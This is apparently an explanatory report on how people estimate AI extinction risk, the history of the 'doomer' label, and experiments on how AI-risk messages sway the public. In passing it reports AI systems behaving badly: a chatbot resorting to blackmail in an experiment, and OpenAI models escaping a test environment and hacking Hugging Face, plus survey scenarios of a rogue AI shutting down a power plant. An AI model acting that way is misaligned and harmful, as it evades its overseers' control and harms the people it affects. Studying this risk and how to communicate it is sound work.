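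| Yoshua Bengio | July 2023 | 20% | A catastrophe, including one in which people turn AI against humanity |
| Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist | April 2024 | Under 0.01% | AI wiping us out, which he thought less likely than an asteroid doing so |
| Geoffrey Hinton | June 2024 | 10–20% | His view after allowing for what others think; over 50% before that |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |

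Marc Andreessen put his probability of doom at zero in June 2024. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety put his above 80% in December 2023, up from about 20% two years earlier.

### What "10%" leaves out

Christiano's figure is 50% or 20%, depending on which bad outcome is meant. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, King (2024) listed many things the expression can refer to, including the chance that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years and the chance that it does so within 80 to 200. He noted that the podcaster Lex Fridman seemed to use it for AI killing us at any time in the indefinite future. Fridman gave 10% in June 2025. The philosopher Toby Ord gave the same figure in October 2023, but his book *The Precipice* defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which people could survive.

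The time span alone can change the implied annual risk tenfold. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, while the same risk spread over a century is about 0.1% a year.

A person's probability of doom also depends on what they assume about policy, which is harder to spot. Suppose Ann thinks there is an 80% chance that governments will stop dangerous development, in which case nobody dies, and a 50% chance of disaster if they don't. Her overall figure is 20% of 50%, or 10%. Ben thinks the risk is 10% whatever governments do. Both say 10%, but Ann has a strong reason to work for a treaty and Ben has none. Ann also sounds calm because she expects other people to be alarmed enough to make governments act.

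The confusion can also hide agreement. A reader commenting on *Stop talking about p(doom)* imagined Alice, who puts the probability of doom at 90%, and Bob, who puts it at 5%. Both think AI will very probably take control from humans and leave them alive. Alice counts that as doom and Bob doesn't, so they argue about vocabulary. They ought to be arguing about whether the loss of control is worth accepting, as Bob thinks it is.

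Hinton lowers his own estimate to 10–20% out of respect for the views of less worried colleagues. That is sensible for him, but anyone who then averages the lower figure with those colleagues' estimates counts their views twice.

### Are the numbers any use to governments?

The most thorough attack on these figures is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton critics of the pause letter. They argue that a forecaster has only a few ways to persuade a sceptic. She can point to past cases, as a car insurer does, but no past case resembles extinction by AI. She can calculate from a theory, as astronomers do with asteroids, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and governance. Otherwise she can ask people to trust her judgement, which in their view makes the number a guess.

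These guesses vary widely. Narayanan and Kapoor cited a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on other questions, put it at 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money for persuading others.

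A forecaster's good record on other questions is weak evidence that their estimates of very rare dangers are accurate, as Narayanan and Kapoor showed with a thought experiment. One forecaster always gives the true probability of an event. Another does the same but never goes below 1%, so she badly overstates very rare dangers. The two differ only on the roughly one event in a hundred whose true probability is under 1%, and there the penalty for her error is tiny. If ε is her floor of 0.01, her average disadvantage is of order ε² under the logarithmic score, which rewards forecasters according to the log of the probability they gave to what happened. The random noise in an average over N forecasts shrinks only as 1/√N, so the disadvantage becomes visible when N is around 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million forecasts. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it takes around 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

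This matters for a disagreement between someone who says 1% and someone who says one in a million. It is a weaker objection to high estimates, because a few dozen cases would expose a forecaster who kept giving 50% to things that hardly ever happen. The problem with high estimates is the lack of similar cases to check.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspected that the numbers run high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and a high p(doom) had become a way to show commitment in the safety community. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has felt such pressure, recalling in *On being wrong about AI* that "rationalist AI doomers" disliked the figure they understood him to have given. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her 15% estimate as techno-optimistic, but Narayanan and Kapoor thought a number a thousandth of that size would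 fit the description better. They argued that officials turn experts' numbers back into vague feelings, so everyone might as well skip the numbers. They disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement but admired it for being blunt and giving no numbers.

Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. It should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader asked in a comment under the essay how they could say that restricting AI was "likely to increase" the risk if nobody can estimate it. They would answer that those who want restrictions carry the burden of proof. That is a principle about liberty, and many countries reverse it for new medicines.

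Defenders of forecasting add that people who refuse to give numbers still make estimates. "Negligible" is an estimate too, and people take such words to mean very different things. When the physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, debated the policy writer Dean Ball, Tegmark put his p(doom) above 90% and Ball put his below 0.1%, which largely explained why they wanted different laws. Changes in a forecast are also useful. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion, while newspapers were still printing confident articles on both sides. However, p(doom) usually lacks the deadline and clear test that this forecast had.

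Comparing two people's p(doom) figures can show that they disagree, but not why. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Fridman's podcast into premises, and had two people check a sample. On extinction, optimists and pessimists disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but rarely about present facts. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the danger above 99%, agreed on what AI could do at the time, and both thought extinction unacceptable. They disagreed about how fast AI would improve and whether people could recover from a failure. The guests of one technical podcast are hardly typical of the public, but they are the sort of people whose p(doom) gets quoted. A legislator would learn more by asking them those two questions than by asking for a percentage.

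### Where "doomer" came from

The word "doomer" predates the dispute over AI. In the 2010s it referred to people online who expected collapse from peak oil, overpopulation or climate change, often implying that they had given up. *Don't be a doomer*, for instance, applied it to people with bleak fringe beliefs about Covid and to those who overstated the climate threat.

In debates about AI, "doomer" mostly lost the sense of giving up. The people it describes tend to campaign, which fatalists would have little reason to do. Yudkowsky gave the older sense some support on April Fools' Day 2022, when he announced that his institute's new strategy was to help humanity "die with slightly more dignity". Despite the date, a colleague later confirmed that the announcement set out his real views. A year later he called in TIME for a worldwide ban, so he evidently thought something was still worth trying.

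"Doomer" was one of several labels that came into use around the same time. Supporters of "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, who want AI built as fast as possible, called their opponents "decels", short for decelerationists. Some people who worried about AI risk spoke of "AI risk deniers". "Doomer" outlasted most of these labels, partly because people in the field used it too. In some Berkeley offices where people work on AI safety or fund it, the word was often simply a name for a set of opinions.

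It was never clear who counted as a doomer. At one party of people in the field, some guests used the word for anyone whose p(doom) was 80% or more. Others included anyone at 5% who thought the problem was worth working on, and others meant only Yudkowsky's circle. The word covers at least three views: that the risk deserves attention, that doom is likely, and that development must stop. A person can hold any one of these without the others. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a statement that the risk deserves attention while building the systems in question. Someone who puts the risk at 5% may want development to stop, because a 5% chance of eight billion deaths amounts to 400 million expected deaths.

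### The critics and their case

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the press covers technology, gave the word its first well-known definition in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* in April 2023. She described doomers as people who have seen too much science fiction and make up scenarios, without evidence, in which AI wipes out humanity. They want AI stopped, believe that only they and a chosen few can stop it, and think frightened people should send money for the effort. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, added that doomers ignore the downsides of what they propose. Weiss-Blatt thought that Yudkowsky and Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, met every criterion. She separately criticized Sam Altman for frightening remarks that she took for marketing.

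In his June 2023 essay, Andreessen extended the word to a whole class of jobs, writing that AI safety experts, AI ethicists and AI risk researchers were "paid to be doomers". *Can Humanity Survive AI* placed him among the "AI boosters", who worry more that regulators will smother a world-saving technology.

The word "doomer" entered government with David Sacks, an investor who became President Trump's adviser on AI. In August 2025 he posted that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that in November Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. By April 2026 he had left the White House and started his own super PAC, and other super PACs were calling the whole AI safety community "doomers", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.

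There is a serious argument behind this hostility, and much of it concerns evidence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that their critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world but have not offered a standard argument that they could answer. They treated *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025, as the nearest thing to one. They wrote that a reader would expect a book with that title to be full of evidence, and they thought it fell short.

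Sacks himself argued that the doomers' predictions had failed. According to his account, quoted in *David Sacks is correct* (2025), they had expected the leading AI model to improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, the leading models were bunched together, kept overtaking one another and were becoming more specialised. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) also quoted his caveat that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". His observation counts against anyone who had predicted one runaway winner by that date, but it doesn't address the fear that several closely matched companies will all build something they can't control. Close competition might even make that more likely.

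Failed predictions make new ones harder to believe. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, by a writer sympathetic to people worried about AI, describes parents who had heard that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s and had then lived through the Y2K and Mayan calendar scares. They responded to each new warning with "This again". It is reasonable to discount warnings from a kind of source that has often been wrong, although the parents' reaction proves nothing about AI. The writer suggested a date on which to pause and reconsider. Few people who give a p(doom) make a similar commitment, so critics can fairly ask what would count as evidence against their estimates.

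The third complaint is that panic does damage even if nobody acts on the most extreme proposals. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) argued that frightening language crowds out calmer discussion and pushes politicians towards rules that would stifle useful products. They accepted that AI can do harm and that many critics discuss it soberly. Their examples of extreme language, such as the June 2023 TIME cover with the words "the end of humanity", are easy to verify. This damage is harder to establish, because someone would have to show that a particular rule was more severe because of the language and that the rule did more harm than good.

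In April 2026 OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, blamed inflammatory talk by "doomers" for the firebombing of Altman's home. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that a Substack account in the suspect's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If the account is his, he knew the book's argument, but whether it motivated him is for the trial to determine.

### Objections to the label

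The main objection to "doomer" is that it turns a belief into an identity. People can change their estimate of a risk when the evidence changes, but leaving a group is harder. Opponents also find it easier to dismiss a group than to answer an argument. King thought his own side had contributed to this by treating a high p(doom) as a badge. He warned that once "doomers" are a single group, opponents can dismiss all of them as soon as one makes a bad argument.

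The usual answer was that people need some name for a movement that spends tens of millions of dollars a year, and its members had not agreed on one. "AI safety" had come to cover biased software and rude chatbots, which is why Yudkowsky preferred "AI notkilleveryoneism". "AI pessimist" would also include Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, who are scathing about the talk of doom. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, proposed a scale based on a person's probability of doom, from "risk fractionalists", below 2%, through "wary" and "alarmed" to "grim", above 80%, but it never caught on. "People who think AI will probably kill everyone" is exact but too long for a headline.

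### Should campaigners say it plainly?

People who share the worry disagree about how openly to state it. Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued for bluntness in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (MIRI, June 2025). He wrote that if a speaker seems ashamed of the idea that AI could kill everyone, listeners will treat it as embarrassing too. He described a dinner at which he urged the guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest concern any of them raised was that future AI might help Iranians with nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that superintelligence might wipe out humanity and that this could begin within three years.

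Soares also thought that hedging looks dishonest. He described California's SB 1047 as more or less a request for annual safety reports from AI companies, which would seem odd coming from supporters who believed that everyone might die. He had urged the drafters to be explicit about extinction. After the governor vetoed the bill, a friend who had helped write it concluded that it had already been slightly too controversial. Soares pointed to politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance, who had talked about regulation as a threat to competition and had evidently never heard it described as a matter of survival. He admitted that he and his friend had each taken the same events as confirmation of their own views.

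His new evidence was the response to the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He recalled approaching seven national security professionals, of whom five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. This surprised his friend. But most of the AI researchers and elected officials they approached declined to comment, most of the celebrities they emailed cold didn't answer, and the members of Congress who liked the book wouldn't say so in public. People put off by the bluntness are more likely to have stayed silent. The friend also pointed out that a message that works in 2025 might have failed in 2023.

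Some people who don't want warnings about AI to lead with extinction say it distracts from present harms, a charge that *Red teaming existential risk from AI* repeats. Others have their audience in mind. Janet Oganah, who makes TikTok videos and took part in a 2026 fellowship for creators covering AI, talks about AI mostly in terms of work and jobs. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer that her viewers may be feeling its effects "in a completely different way" from people in San Francisco.

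Some of this is a dispute about jargon. King wanted campaigners to drop p(doom) because it invites arguments about probability theory, and to say instead that companies are "gambling with our lives on an unproven technology". That wording is still blunt, and similar to how Soares writes. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, came to a similar view by talking to strangers in bars and airports. Terms like "recursive self-improvement" meant nothing to them, but "I think we might all die" made them want to hear more.

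Alarm attracts attention. The YouTuber Drew Spartz's video about an experiment in which a chatbot resorted to blackmail flopped at first. After he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, it drew 10 million views. But views measure curiosity, and someone drawn in by the word "murder" may come away thinking the whole subject is silly.

### Who got called a doomer

Weiss-Blatt did not call everyone who worried about AI a doomer. On 2 April 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who doubted that robots would take over but feared that misinformation would undermine democracy, wondered online whether he counted as one. She said no, because her definition required talk of AI wiping out humanity.

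Others were less careful. Andreessen's list two months later included AI ethicists, many of whom considered talk of extinction a distraction. Fortune (2025) presented Sacks's August post partly as an answer to worries about the economy. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) described the "doomer mindset" as the view that unconstrained AI will eventually do humanity more harm than good. That definition includes people who worry only about mass unemployment. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley even included the editor Michael Cuenco among their examples of panic because he wanted a lasting ban on advanced AI in many industries to protect people's economic security.

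There is less evidence about people who ask only for testing or only for protection of children. The super PACs do call the entire AI safety community "doomers", including those whose main request is a safety report. This suggests that the label depends at least as much on people's alliances as on what they say. The super PACs accuse "doomers" of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic, which got early money from some of the safety movement's largest donors. A campaigner with the same donors could face that accusation even if they talked only about jobs.

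Leaving extinction out of a speech might spare the speaker some ridicule from critics like Weiss-Blatt, who focus on what people say. It would probably have little effect on opponents who object to regulation itself.

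## Experiments on AI risk messages

Experiments are a better guide than opponents' insults to how a message affects ordinary listeners, because opponents choose their words partly based on whom they are fighting. If a researcher randomly assigns some people to read about extinction and others to read about lost jobs, the two groups should be alike in other respects, so any later difference between them is probably due to the texts. The researcher also controls how many people each message reaches, which nobody could do with the pause letter or the TIME article.

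The results of these experiments depend on what experimenters ask participants after they read a warning. Readers may think a catastrophe is more likely, worry about it more, or become readier to act by favouring a new rule, signing a petition or changing their vote. They may also decide that the person warning them is a crank. Someone can have more than one of these reactions, such as believing a warning but disliking the person who gave it. Experimenters have mostly measured belief and concern, and a few have measured willingness to act. Experimenters have rarely measured hostility to the messenger, which is the reaction closest to what people mean by a backlash against "doomers".

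### Extinction headlines and present harms

The largest study tests the claim that extinction talk distracts people from the harms AI does now. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about present harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

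The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third. They should have fallen if the headlines had crowded out those harms. The 0.12 rise was too small to rule out chance once Hoes and Gilardi had corrected for the number of comparisons. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and 69 tests of effects that don't exist would produce three or four false positives on average at the usual threshold of one in twenty.

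One result did suggest that extinction warnings distract people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.051). When Hoes and Gilardi asked the same question in the third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and well within the range of chance.

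Participants in every group thought AI was more able and more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two about equally. The likelihood question covered only the next ten years, though, so a participant who expected a catastrophe in 2045 would have rated extinction unlikely.

This is good evidence that reading a few headlines won't make people care less about bias or lost jobs. But the critics of 2023 were mostly complaining about the attention of journalists, funders and legislators, who have to choose which dangers to focus on. Survey participants don't, because they can give every danger the highest rating. Hoes was cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

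*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a later campaigning essay, welcomes the finding but argues that extinction is the wrong frame for getting the public to vote, write letters or sign petitions. The essay makes an exception for politicians, because three people at the campaign group ControlAI persuaded more than a hundred parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures while talking about catastrophic risk. Hoes and Gilardi's ratings can't show whether politicians and the public should hear different messages. They also asked participants about petitions and AI policy, but the results in their article concern what people think AI might do.

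### Beliefs before and after a warning

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of the risk of human extinction from AI, tested whether news coverage raises that awareness. Its *Paper Summary* describes a study that divided 500 Americans and Dutch people among ten surveys, each built around one article or video. Before and after reading or watching the item, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had a larger effect than articles. People who had become more aware of the risk widely supported a government role in regulating AI, but the warnings did not increase support for military involvement in its development.

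The group repeated the exercise in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven new items, including Yudkowsky's article in TIME, published only weeks earlier. According to Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news*, his article raised the average estimate of extinction by 11 percentage points, more than any of the other six. Readers' concern rose by 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. After reading it, 48% ranked AI higher among the possible causes of extinction than they had before, or named it for the first time. The figure for an item from The Economist was 52%, but each survey had 50 people, so the difference is two readers. For the two items from Fox News, the figure was only about 30%.

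The most criticised text of that spring therefore persuaded its readers at least as well as milder coverage did. This counts against the idea that ordinary readers rejected the whole warning because of the sentence about air strikes. The questions were about how likely extinction was and how much it worried readers, so the answers don't show whether they disliked Yudkowsky's proposed treaty.

Neither study had a control group. Participants saw the same question again after reading an article about a danger, so they could easily guess which answer the researcher hoped for. They came from Prolific, a pool of paid survey takers. A reader of the first study pointed out that its members lean left, since 74% had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Hoes and Gilardi also used Prolific, but they balanced their samples by ideology.

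In 2024 AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project, ran a test that shows why a control matters, described in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Participants gave their probability that advanced AI would cause extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered, read one of eleven short arguments, and gave their probability again. One of the eleven was a dummy, introduced like the others as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but arguing only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants found it the third most compelling. It did poorly at raising estimates, but two of the real arguments did worse.

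In the main round, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and the rest didn't change it. The average rose by about 1.3 points for the genuine arguments. The 500 participants were spread over eleven arguments, so each argument had about 45 readers, of whom on average roughly nine moved up and seven moved down. Before reading anything, participants who chose from buttons marked with ranges also gave much lower probabilities than those who typed a number or moved a slider. These figures are a reason for caution about any claim that a message raised the public's p(doom) by a point or two.

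In an earlier round with 40 people, by contrast, 21 lowered their estimates and only seven raised them, although many said they found the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts had listed counterarguments under each argument in that round. When it removed them in other rounds, estimates tended to rise. The sample was small, but the result is relevant to most of the other studies, whose participants read a warning without a rebuttal. In public debate, people who hear that AI may kill everyone will soon hear someone else dismiss the claim.

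People who hear objections can still become more worried if the speaker gets to answer them. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, put objections to him for about 35 minutes, and then the audience asked questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) matched the answers of 89 people surveyed both before and after. Their mean estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The share who agreed that the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

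Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Two people are too few to show that experts react badly, as Kestin and Soares acknowledged, but one would expect this sort of difference if people who already know the arguments learn less from a talk.

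These results can't be assumed to hold for the general public. The attendees had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% of them agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement before the talk, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The study had no control group, and Soares, who gave the talk, was one of the two people measuring its effect. Forty people completed only the first survey. Some may have left for unrelated reasons, but the group would also include anyone who left in irritation, whose responses matter most for studying backlash.

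### Ranking the messages

A common reply to results like these is that people who believe in a danger may not act on it. Philip Trippenbach of the Seismic Foundation and three colleagues made this case in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. In October 2025 they asked 1,063 Americans which messages would most motivate them to act, for instance by signing a petition or writing to a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk.

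The experiment used best-worst choice, also called maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages at random, and the person picked the most compelling and the least compelling. Each person saw each message about 3.3 times on average, and across the whole sample each message appeared roughly 3,500 times, in varying combinations. This method has an advantage over asking people to rate messages from one to ten, because many people give high marks to everything, and here they have to choose.

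Messages about jobs ranked first and messages about children second. The three messages about children got the most consistent scores, which suggests that people responded to the subject itself. Messages about weapons did moderately well and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk came last. The paper's summary calls it the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

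Such a ranking can't reveal a backlash. In the simplest scoring, a message gains a point each time someone picks it as best and loses one each time someone picks it as worst. Each question adds one point and subtracts one, so the scores of all 18 messages sum to zero, and some must be negative however persuasive the messages are.

Best-worst choice ranks messages against each other, so it can't show whether a message gains or loses support compared with no message at all. Suppose that 10% of people would sign a petition without seeing a message, and 30% would sign after seeing one about jobs. A message about extinction would rank below the jobs message whether it got 25% to sign, more than doubling the number of signatures, or only 5%, halving it. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs a control group that sees no message, which this study didn't have.

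Each theme was also represented by only three sentences. The mental health theme did badly largely because of one, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average was about zero. Better sentences about extinction might also have scored higher, though *From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that the theme mattered more than the wording. The winning theme was jobs. In focus groups, the same researchers found that people worry a great deal about their jobs but rarely connect this with politics, and often think it is up to them to retrain. So a message about jobs can be the most motivating of four on a screen and still motivate very few people to call a legislator's office.

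Trippenbach and his colleagues use three ideas from psychology to explain why extinction messages did poorly: people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with anything unconnected to their own lives. They acknowledge that they inferred this from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence for AI. The first idea is hard to reconcile with the before-and-after studies, in which people who read about possible human extinction mostly accepted the claim and raised their estimates of the risk. Perhaps they accepted it and then preferred not to think about it. The researchers also consider an obvious counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which portrayed nuclear war and affected public opinion. They reply that its audience had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that millions of people could remember bombed cities.

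### Support for rules

A few experiments come close to testing whether warnings reduce public support for a policy. In an early one, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021), some participants in a national survey read a single sentence about AI. One version said that some people say AI can make people safer and improve lives. Another said that some people say it brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 58% among those who read neither, 59% after the hopeful sentence and 55% after the frightening one. These differences are tiny, and because the frightening sentence mixes disruption with the end of humanity, the experiment can't show which of them had an effect. But if that sentence changed opinion at all, it lowered support for developing AI, as someone giving a warning would want.

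Three other researchers tested whole articles on about 3,000 Americans in May 2024. A control group read only a short definition of AI. One group also read a mock news story of about 400 words on AI's benefits, and another read a story of similar length on its risks to jobs, health care, public safety, education and the quality of life. People who read about the risks became less supportive of developing AI, and their support for federal regulation rose by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale. They also became slightly more inclined to think that science replaces old problems with new ones, a side effect that campaigners might not welcome. The article on benefits did not reduce support for regulation.

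The researchers excluded anyone in the two article groups who spent less than 30 seconds on the page. That is a sensible rule for measuring how an article affects people who read it, but it would also have removed anyone who saw the headline, dismissed it and left. Nobody in the control group faced the same test.

A narrower example concerns data centers and their electricity use. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found that a message about AI's environmental harm raised support for regulation, while one about its environmental benefits lowered it.

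Warnings about concrete harms have their intended effect, at least for a few minutes. There is less evidence on whether extinction warnings increase support for regulation. The research lacks an experiment that compares a message about extinction, a message about jobs or children, and a control group, and asks participants about a specific law.

People may also have pictured different things when they read "AI". For *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the FrameWorks Institute asked 250 people to define the term before running experiments with 7,867 adults on how to talk about biased systems. Some described computation, such as machine learning or mathematical algorithms, and others described a sentient, autonomous being. A definition stating that AI has no awareness made people focus less on the idea of a conscious machine. A warning about losing control of AI probably sounds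 very different to people who think of it as computation than to people who think of it as a sentient being.

### Company chiefs and a break-in

The clearest sign that the choice of witness matters comes from dial tests that Engagious, a research firm, ran in the summer of 2026. Participants turned a dial up or down as they listened so that researchers could follow their reactions moment by moment. Conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women took part in separate groups (Engagious, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). The script began with present problems such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, went on to future catastrophes, and ended with six things government could do, including federal testing of AI systems and a compulsory "kill switch" for use in a crisis.

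In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, listeners heard that they should take catastrophe seriously because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Over the next few weeks, full details emerged of how OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. For the second round, in August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with this story. Most participants had never heard it, and many were horrified. Engagious reported a sizable persuasive effect and wrote that listeners no longer saw the future dangers as implausible "fearmongering".

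This fits the point about *The Day After*. An audience that has a real event to think about may accept a larger danger that it would otherwise dismiss as a film plot. Participants mentioned many films, including *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*, but the new script had prompted this with a line conceding that the danger sounded like Hollywood.

That admission was one of several changes between the rounds. Engagious also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had scored poorly, with the claim that it is dehumanising, which scored much better. The two rounds took place weeks apart, and nobody randomly assigned participants to the scripts. Engagious did not report the number of participants or name a client. The break-in may well have won people over, but these tests can't separate its effect from that of the other changes.

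The policy finding looks more robust because it appeared in both rounds. In the first round, participants supported all six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives remained wary of "more regulation" in general but liked specific measures better. Some conservative men feared that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, and most of them favoured a binding international agreement, which is closer to Yudkowsky's remedy than one might expect. If people will support a testing law for their children's sake, campaigners for it may not need to convince them that everyone could die.

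Other results on messengers are mixed. In AI Impacts' test, the argument that experts are worried was the worst of the eleven at raising people's estimates, although campaigners use it most in public. In Brodeur and colleagues' environmental experiment, it made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message. The Existential Risk Observatory found that items from trusted outlets tended to raise awareness more. More than 80% of participants expressed some trust in The Economist, CNN, CNBC and TIME, compared with an average of about 58% for Fox News. But the items also differed in length and content, and a left-leaning sample would be expected to distrust Fox.

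### Candidates who take a side

A politician's position can lose votes even if everyone finds it believable. In *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, with extra respondents in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Michigan, Tennessee and Utah. Each person read about a Democratic or Republican candidate for their district in 2026, who took one of three stances: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting what states may do to regulate AI, or speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centers. Toscano and Stone assigned the party and the stance at random, and asked whether the stance would make the person more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

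Supporting liability for harm to children helped candidates of both parties among both Trump and Harris voters. In the 17 states where Trump had done best in 2024, Republican candidates who wanted to stop states from regulating AI lost support among both parties' voters, but in the most Democratic states, Republican voters liked such candidates. Republicans nationally were close to neutral on faster permits for power plants, and Democrats strongly opposed them.

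Random assignment makes the comparison between stances fair. The size of the effects is less certain, because people who say a single issue would change their vote often still vote for their usual party. Toscano and Stone themselves advised treating these answers cautiously. Their employer, the Institute for Family Studies, had publicly opposed preemption before the survey, but they said they had worded the questions neutrally, and some respondents complained that the survey favoured the AI industry.

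The result supports the concrete-harm framing, since a politician can evidently talk about protecting children from AI without losing support. But no candidate in the experiment warned of extinction or called for a pause, so the experiment did not test whether politicians lose support when they talk about extinction.

One other question in the survey comes closer to loss of control. It asked when AI companies should face major fines, and 69% chose the case of an AI system that goes rogue and shuts down a power plant. About as many chose the case of a chatbot that persuades a depressed teenager to commit suicide (70%), and far fewer chose one that gives a student wrong answers (43%). People seem willing to punish a company for losing control of its system when they can picture what the system did.

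Toscano and Stone also showed respondents statements by five public figures without naming them. Pope Leo XIV's call for developers to cultivate moral discernment won 60% agreement, Josh Hawley's charge that AI works against the working man won 44%, and David Sacks's statement about cutting red tape won 35%. Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation did worst, with 32% agreeing and 31% disagreeing. The people who popularised "doomer" as an insult evidently did not speak for a large majority, though the results don't reflect what voters think of Sacks, Hawley or the Pope themselves.

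### Messages that still need a test

The table covers the studies in which participants heard about extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

| Study | Comparison | Belief or concern | Willingness to act | Reaction to the messenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bingaman and colleagues | Random, with a group that read no message | No | Support for developing, funding or banning AI | No |
| Existential Risk Observatory, two studies | Before and after | Both | Views on regulation or a moratorium | Trust in the outlet |
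| Hoes and Gilardi | Random, with a group that read no headlines | Both | Petition and policy questions | No |
| AI Impacts | Before and after, with a dummy argument | Belief | No | No |
| *From Catastrophic to Concrete* | Messages ranked against one another | No | Which message would motivate most | No |
| Kestin and Soares | Before and after | Both | No | No |
| Engagious | Two rounds with different scripts | Both | Support for six policies | Only whether company chiefs persuaded |

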